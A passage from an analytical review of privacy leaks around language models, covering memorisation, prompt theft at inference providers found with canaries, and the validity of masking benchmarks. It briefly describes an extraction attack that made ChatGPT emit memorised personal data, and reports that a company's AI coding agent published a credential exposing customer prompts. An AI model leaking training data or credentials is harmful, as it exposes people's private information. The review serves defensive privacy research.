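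Masking direct identifiers helped a great deal but was not sufficient. If Ruth's record began "X, 34, a signal engineer from Eastmere", a model trained on it might still fill in the age or the job. Boutet and Magnana count an identifier as reproduced even if the model puts it in the wrong place, so some of their cases may be ordinary guesses, such as a common hospital name. Their models have about 110 and 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models, and they did not measure a rate for any deployed model.

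To remove identifiers that a model has already memorised, they reset half of the last layer at random and train the model again without using those identifiers as targets. One further pass removed much of the memorised material. However, the method needs a list of the terms to forget, so it depends on a label policy, as a masking tool does. An indirect identifier that nobody listed would stay in the model.

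In a second experiment, on text from self-published books, BERT most often produced the terms that had occurred most often in training. This supports the view of Mireshghallah and Li that fine-tuning on a small dataset is riskier than pretraining on web text. A username that appears on every line of a VPN log is much more likely to be memorised than an address that appears once on an old web page.

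In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to emit training text by telling it to repeat one word forever. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. A deployed model could therefore hold such data and release it under attack, but the study did not measure how often an ordinary user would have seen any. The model is also three years old, and no comparable measurement of the leading models of late 2026 seems to be public.

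More recent evidence about training data comes from Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, which describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open training data. The scan found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

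Recall counts that credential as one string, the same as a first name. The credential also leaks without memorisation, since anyone can download the dataset and read it. Masking it before publication would have prevented both this exposure and leaks through memorisation.

### Two million planted secrets

Most companies use models that run on someone else's computers, and their prompts may pass through several other companies on the way. An app often sends its requests to a router, which forwards each one to an inference provider, the company that runs the model. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that encryption protects the text between these companies, but each of them decrypts it. Each can therefore read or store the whole prompt.

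HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested this chain directly. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained canaries, which are false secrets that reveal a leak when someone uses them. Some were keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and others were server passwords, web addresses or references to private code repositories.

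Moore's team sent each canary in only one prompt to one provider, and controlled the systems where anyone would have to try it. If a key sent only to provider A on 21 October was later used in a login attempt, someone must have obtained it from that prompt, somewhere between the team's computer and provider A's storage. The method requires neither the provider's cooperation nor access to the model.

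The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the first by mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Dragos has not named the providers. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

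In the largest breach, attackers took about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request the team sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they must have been copying the traffic where it first arrived. Within hours they began testing keys, then searched for stored files and more credentials and tried to create new users. One key planted on 21 October was still in use three weeks later, according to Faisal.

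Other leaks happened without a break-in, on a marketplace where anyone can offer to run a model and requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers switched on ordinary request logging and read the requests they received. One of them, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the team's test servers. The same person tried several AWS keys. One of these had reached the marketplace through a different router, whose operator forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

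Many of the leaked prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider should not store the text after answering. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened the links from about two thirds of those marked with this setting or with "no data collection". Some prompts that the team had sent to American companies reselling the lab's models led to the same visits. In another case, a link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

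An automated system can open a link from a prompt without a person reading the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice from the Chinese company MiniMax, which said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests and visited them automatically. Some of these requests were marked Zero Data Retention. MiniMax said it had switched the system off where it found it and had found no other sign of disclosure to third parties. The use of a stolen AWS key is stronger evidence of harm, because the thief has to use it on purpose.

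OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company responded by removing three providers and withdrawing Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter uses "endpoint" to mean one provider's offer of one model. The company found no breach of its own systems and plans to run similar canary tests regularly.

The study does not give a leak rate. Dividing the roughly 200 stolen keys by the two million prompts, which gives 0.01%, would not produce a useful one because the thefts were concentrated at a few providers in a few periods. Canaries detect only thieves who use what they steal. Someone who copied the prompts to read customers' business plans would have left no trace, so the true number of breached providers could be higher than three.

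Several companies disclosed incidents of their own that month:

- Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers that prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had saved samples for testing, and that an AI coding agent then published a credential that unlocked them. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys.
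- NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models. The intruder could have watched requests on one server as the server processed them, including requests in a "confidential" mode.
- Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, describes a breach at an inference provider that exposed chats from another company's product. Someone using Notion might never have heard of Fireworks AI.

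Staff and contractors can also read prompts without a breach. Based on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Whether this counts as exposure depends on what users had agreed to and could reasonably expect.

### What masking would have saved

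Testing a model's behaviour could not have revealed the thefts that Dragos found, because the attackers copied requests before a model processed them, and in some cases no model ever did. The attackers would have obtained the same keys even if the model had perfect scores on *CIMemories* and RedactionBench. The sellers who logged prompts did not need the model's answers either.

A privacy setting would not have stopped the break-ins. As Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Such settings can still reduce how many companies receive the text. For example, OpenRouter customers can restrict requests to Zero Data Retention endpoints, although the default allows providers that may store data.

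Masking on the company's own computers would have limited the damage at every later point in the chain, because the thief, the seller and the monitoring system would all have received placeholders. A masking tool's score can therefore help predict how much a breach at a provider would reveal, though not whether one will happen.

If the attackers had stolen 200 logs like those in CyberMaskQA instead of 200 keys, a tool with Ministral's recall would have cut the number of readable identifiers from about 1,712 to 128. About 97 of the logs would still have contained at least one readable identifier, assuming the tool missed each identifier independently of the others.

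A filter's recall on each type of identifier matters more than its average recall. Privacy Filter's recall on passwords and other secrets implies that 58 of 200 stolen secrets would have stayed readable if a cue came before each one, and 128 if there were no cues. AWS keys are easier to detect than this suggests, because the first half of each key pair has a fixed length and usually starts with AKIA, so a simple rule can find it. The other half and passwords made up by employees have no such prefix.

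The thief would also have received everything the tool was not meant to hide. A masked prompt can still contain source code, a plan to close an office, or a description that fits only one vet in Eastmere. Masking works well against someone who wants credentials to use the same day, but less well against someone willing to read the text and search the web.

A company can combine masking with Moore's method. After removing its real secrets, it can add a false one, called a canary, to some of its prompts and treat any use of the canary as a sign of a leak. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos recommends planting canaries this way.

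When a task needs the raw values, a company can still choose who receives them. Sending prompts directly to the model provider avoids routers and resellers, but a breach at the provider could still expose the data. If the company runs an open model on its own machines, the provider doesn't receive the data either. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work. An agent on such a machine could still disclose the data, for example by emailing Ruth's diagnosis to her manager.

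## Testing whether benchmark scores predict exposure

A company that chooses a masking tool by its benchmark score is using that score to predict exposure. Psychologists have to defend similar predictions because they can only measure personality traits indirectly, through tests. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the same question to language-model benchmarks.

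### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity rests on several kinds of evidence. The table gives the four that matter most for masking.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers every important part of what it is meant to measure | A masking test for logs includes file paths and host names as well as people's names |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same thing | A tool with high recall on one set of logs also has high recall on another |
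| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow some other ability | A masking score does not just reflect how well a model writes JSON |
| Predictive | Scores forecast a later outcome | Tools with higher scores this year let fewer identifiers leave the company next year |

A benchmark can have one kind of validity without the others. For example, CyberMaskQA's 12 labels give it reasonable content validity for security logs, but nobody seems to have tested whether its scores predict anything.

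Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. The review also stops at 2024 and covers every kind of ability, so it doesn't show how masking benchmarks perform.

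A strong correlation between two tests can mislead, because both scores may depend on model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and in a standard statistical analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size rather than general ability. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

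The same thing could happen with privacy tests. Suppose that masking scores and restraint scores have a correlation of 0.49 across many models, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with model size. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is:

(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0

In this example, a company choosing between two 8-billion-parameter models would learn nothing about their restraint from their masking scores.

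Kearns also proposes a method that separates size from ability. It predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an earlier method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. None of the tasks concerned safety or privacy.

Tests of agents have a different problem with discriminant validity. If an agent crashes before it sends an email, it leaks nothing and looks safe. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (2026) therefore recommends scoring an agent's capability and safety separately.

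### Vendors' leaderboards

If all masking tests measured the same ability, a tool that did well on one would do well on the rest. Three companies with masking products publish their own tests, and each company's product ranks first on its own test.

| Benchmark | Test text | Main measure | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyBench v2.5 (Tonic) | Synthetic emails, Slack messages and documents from 21 invented workspaces | Recall combined with the consistency of the surrogates | Tonic |
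| OpamiBench Multi (Opami) | 1,558 documents in 39 languages | Share of private details hidden in full | Opami |
| CyberPII-Bench (Alias Robotics) | 79 entries from the company's security exercises | F2 | Alias Robotics |

The choice of measure can decide the winner. Alias Robotics' *Privacy Benchmarks* explains that F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

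In the earlier example of a log with 10 identifiers, the cautious and sparing models both had an F1 of 0.75, but the cautious model's F2 would be 0.83 and the sparing model's 0.65. Favouring recall, as F2 does, is sensible for privacy, but it also benefits a company that sells a cautious model.

Label policies differ too. For the address `192.168.1.100:5050`, Alias Robotics masks the IP address and leaves the port number, 5050, visible. CyberMaskQA's label covers the port number as well, so no tool can match both answer keys exactly.

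Presidio and a model from the GLiNER2 family appear on both Tonic's and Opami's leaderboards. The table compares the share of labelled identifiers they missed, according to Ferrara's *PrivacyBench, the open benchmark for end-to-end de-identification* and Constantin's (2026) *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*.

| Tool | Missed on Tonic's test | Missed on Opami's test |
|---|---|---|
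| Presidio | 12.9% | 68.6% |
| GLiNER2 (Tonic) or GLiNER2-PII (Opami) | 32.0% | 31.9% |

Tonic's results would lead a buyer to choose Presidio, while Opami's would lead them to choose GLiNER2. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Opami counts an identifier as hidden only if the tool masks all of it, while Tonic accepts any overlap. The two tests probably used different versions of GLiNER2. Opami's test also covers 39 languages, and on RAT-Bench Presidio protected people much less well in Spanish and Chinese than in English. Settings explain a small part of the gap, since Presidio's miss rate on Opami's test fell to 63.6% when detection of organisation names was switched on.

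Even two versions of one company's test can give different results for the same tools. In Tonic's first version, which used plain text and five types of identifier, Presidio and GLiNER2 had almost the same recall (89.0% and 88.6%). In the current version, which has ten types and includes PDF and Word files, Presidio's recall is 87.1% and GLiNER2's is 68.0%. Both results may be correct for the text tested. If so, "masking ability" is several abilities, and a company needs a test whose documents resemble its own.

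Tonic's results also show how an incomplete answer key can raise scores. The company's generator produced a key that covers the main characters and their organisations, but not every name in the text. Claude Opus 5's recall was 95.1% against this key, but 84.9% against the labels of human annotators, who marked all the identifiers in most of the text from six of the 21 workspaces. The recall of Tonic's own pipeline fell less, from 96.4% to 94.3%. Some of the change in both scores may come from using fewer workspaces.

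A vendor can come first on its own test without cheating, because a company that thinks consistent surrogates are important will build a product that produces them and a test that gives credit for them. Tonic and Opami have both published their data and scoring code, so outsiders can check the results. Opami's founder, Greg Stoos, ran all of its tests himself, including those on four benchmarks built by others. He calls those four "a cross-check and not an independent test".

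Another risk of publishing the answers is that later models may train on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret for this reason.

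### From synthetic rankings to leaks in use

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader test than the vendors' tests. It has 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of identifier and formats that include log entries. It also labels partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an account number, and divides identifiers into three levels of sensitivity.

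This design reveals failures that an overall score hides. On a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive identifiers but only 7% of the most sensitive ones, such as religion, diagnoses and criminal offences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive. Privacy Filter, whose performance OpenAI describes as "frontier-level", had an F1 on REDACT of only 0.512 with partial overlap and 0.171 with exact spans, partly because its eight categories fit the 51 types poorly.

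Recall on sensitive identifiers might predict harm better than overall F1 does. But the sensitivity labels were the least reliable part of the dataset, and human agreement on them was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.25). Vats and colleagues also warn that generated text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text does.

REDACT includes software for comparing how tools rank on synthetic and real text, but Vats and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two rankings. They explain that public collections of real text are too narrow. The Text Anonymization Benchmark, for example, contains only English court cases, so a correlation measured where it overlaps with REDACT would be weak evidence about chat messages in Hindi. Clinical notes are an obvious next step, but access requires an agreement that would have taken too long. PII-Bench did report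 such a correlation, but only for short biographies.

There is reason to doubt that the rankings would match closely. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used language models to write new versions of two reading tests. The new items were often valid, but they were easier for models than the ones people had written. If generated masking items are also too easy, the best tools will all score near the top, and their order will depend on a few items.

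A correlation between benchmark scores and results on real text would show only that the scores predict how well a tool finds identifiers in real documents. Showing that they predict exposure also requires evidence of what happens to the data after masking. No published study appears to have compared masking scores with leaks observed in use, though a company may have done so internally.

The closest research measures several outcomes on the same text. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, describes a study that ran 15 detectors on one set of clinical documents and measured detection, usefulness and re-identification. Earlier studies usually measured these on different data, so it was impossible to tell how one affected another. Maier concludes that clinical text becomes very safe when enough detectors work together. However, an attack by researchers only estimates what a real leak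 would expose, because the people who obtain a hospital's files may know more than the researchers or try less hard.

Outcome data are scarce because outsiders can't see what happens inside an AI provider. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026), a US government team's announcement of its own masking tool, argues that AI companies' privacy guarantees are "almost impossible to verify". Fraud victims also have little chance of tracing the fraud to a particular prompt. The Dragos canary study showed that outsiders can detect some thefts, but it did not compare masking tools.

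### What a test without leaks can rule out

A small test can miss a leak rate that would matter in use. If a system leaks on a share p of items, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible leak rate ≈ 3 / n

For 250 items, the limit is 1.2%. (The interval used for the screenshot test gives 1.5%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

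| Items tested without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks in a million prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 3.8% | 38,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the test can't confirm that. A system that leaks on 0.1% of prompts has a 78% chance of completing a 250-item test without a leak. Over a million prompts, it would leak about 1,000 times.

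The limit is higher if the items resemble each other. CyberMaskQA's 250 items might carry only as much information as 54 independent ones, which would raise the limit to 3/54, or 5.6%. That is 56,000 leaks in a million prompts. The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a system that handles 300,000 synthetic résumés perfectly could still fail on VPN logs.

### A study that could settle the question

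A convincing study would score masking tools on a benchmark and then measure what private data each one fails to mask in real use. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the tools.** The researchers select about 30 tools, including several of similar quality, and fix their settings before the study starts.
2. **Collect real text.** Several organisations draw random samples of the prompts that staff write. Trained annotators inside each organisation label every identifier, including those that no tool flags.
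3. **Write matched synthetic items.** For each real prompt, the team writes a synthetic one with the same format, length and types of identifier.
4. **Follow live use.** The organisations assign tools to teams at random. The researchers plant canaries in some prompts and record what leaves the company.
5. **Count the people exposed.** The researchers compare each tool's benchmark score with the number of people whose information became visible.

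Using 30 tools matters because a correlation based on only a few is very uncertain. With four tools, a useless benchmark has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them in exactly the right order. If a study of ten tools found a correlation of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.13 to 0.92. With 30 tools, the range would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.85.

The tools also need to be close in quality, like those a buyer usually chooses among. The researchers should check whether the benchmark predicts exposure better than a simple fact such as model size.

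The study could borrow a standard from face recognition to compare real and synthetic text. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that synthetic photographs can serve as a benchmark only if scores on them correlate with scores on real ones, and at least rank the models in the same order. It also measures the average difference between the two sets of scores. The invented figures below show why the study needs to measure this difference too.

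| Tool | Recall on synthetic items | Recall on real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 88% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 65% |

The order is the same and the correlation is above 0.99, so a buyer could safely use the synthetic test to choose Tool A. But recall differs by an average of 17 points.

The study needs to run during live use because staff may stop masking prompts if a tool ruins too many answers. A test on stored text would credit that tool with protecting prompts that staff might have sent unmasked.

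Canaries could follow the three kinds in *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of leaks between cooperating agents: unique markers, which are the easiest to find; false card numbers that pass the usual checks, which test whether a tool recognises a format; and facts written in plain language, which test whether it understands the text. A false password can trigger an alarm when a thief tries it, but a fact such as a false diagnosis can't be used to log in. To count the facts that get past a tool, the researchers would therefore need their own server to record the masked text as it leaves the company.

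Counting thefts alone would not distinguish the tools, because thefts would be too rare. Suppose the study planted canaries in two million prompts, as Dragos did, and divided them among 30 tools, or about 67,000 prompts each. If thieves tried one secret in every 10,000, there would be about seven attempted thefts per tool. A tool with 92.5% recall would prevent all but 0.5 on average, and one with 99% recall would prevent all but 0.07. Most tools would therefore end the study with no thefts, whatever their quality. The number of identifiers that reach the recording server would be a much more sensitive measure.

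Counting people instead of identifiers can change which tool looks safer. Suppose two tools each leave 60 identifiers visible in the same logs. One misses `k_patel` 60 times, while the other misses the usernames of 60 different employees. They have the same recall, but the first exposes one person and the second exposes 60.

The count should also reflect severity, since a stranger can do more with a password than with a date. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, has drafted a six-stage scale for grading incidents and aims to publish benchmarks in 2027 based on its list of risks. If researchers adopted a shared scale like this, they could compare results from different companies.

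### Costs and ethical limits

Labelling would take a lot of skilled work. If two people each spent five minutes on each of 10,000 prompts, they would need about 1,700 hours between them, roughly a year's work for one person. A sample of this size could measure a 2% leak rate to within about 0.3 percentage points if the prompts were independent. The organisations would also need secure computers, legal advice and staff who understand their logs.

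Labelling exposes private data to the annotators. Organisations could limit this by using staff who already have access to the logs, but many of the people mentioned in prompts are customers or patients who never agreed to take part. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the benefit justifies reading their information, and might exclude the most sensitive records. Researchers would then have little evidence about the text where a leak does the most harm.

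Researchers also cannot send real records through a tool they expect to fail and wait for a thief to use the records. They could test all the tools on real text inside the secure setting, but for live prompts use only tools the company already considers acceptable. If they discovered a serious leak, they would have to stop it and warn the people affected, even though this would change the outcome they were measuring. The study would therefore have to estimate the final harm from separate measurements of missed identifiers and stolen canaries.

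Attempts to identify people raise a similar problem. The researchers could try to identify only employees who volunteer, but volunteers may have more or less information online than other people. A canary in the form of a realistic false password could also start an investigation at a provider. Using keys to empty accounts, as Dragos did, reduces this risk.

Other researchers could not download the real prompts to check the results. The organisations could instead accept outsiders' tools, run them inside the secure setting and publish only the scores. This would also keep the test items out of later models' training data. Someone other than a vendor should run the system, since every vendor has a reason to prefer certain labels and measures.

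The result would eventually go out of date because vendors will tune their products to any score that buyers trust. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, that a score can then improve while the quality it represents does not. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison with new prompts and new tools.

A cheaper study could use existing data. Researchers could run the same tools, with the same settings, on the tests from Tonic, Opami and REDACT and on real court cases and clinical notes. This would show whether the synthetic tests agree with each other and whether their rankings of the tools hold for both kinds of real document. The study would take perhaps a few weeks once the researchers had permission to use the clinical notes.
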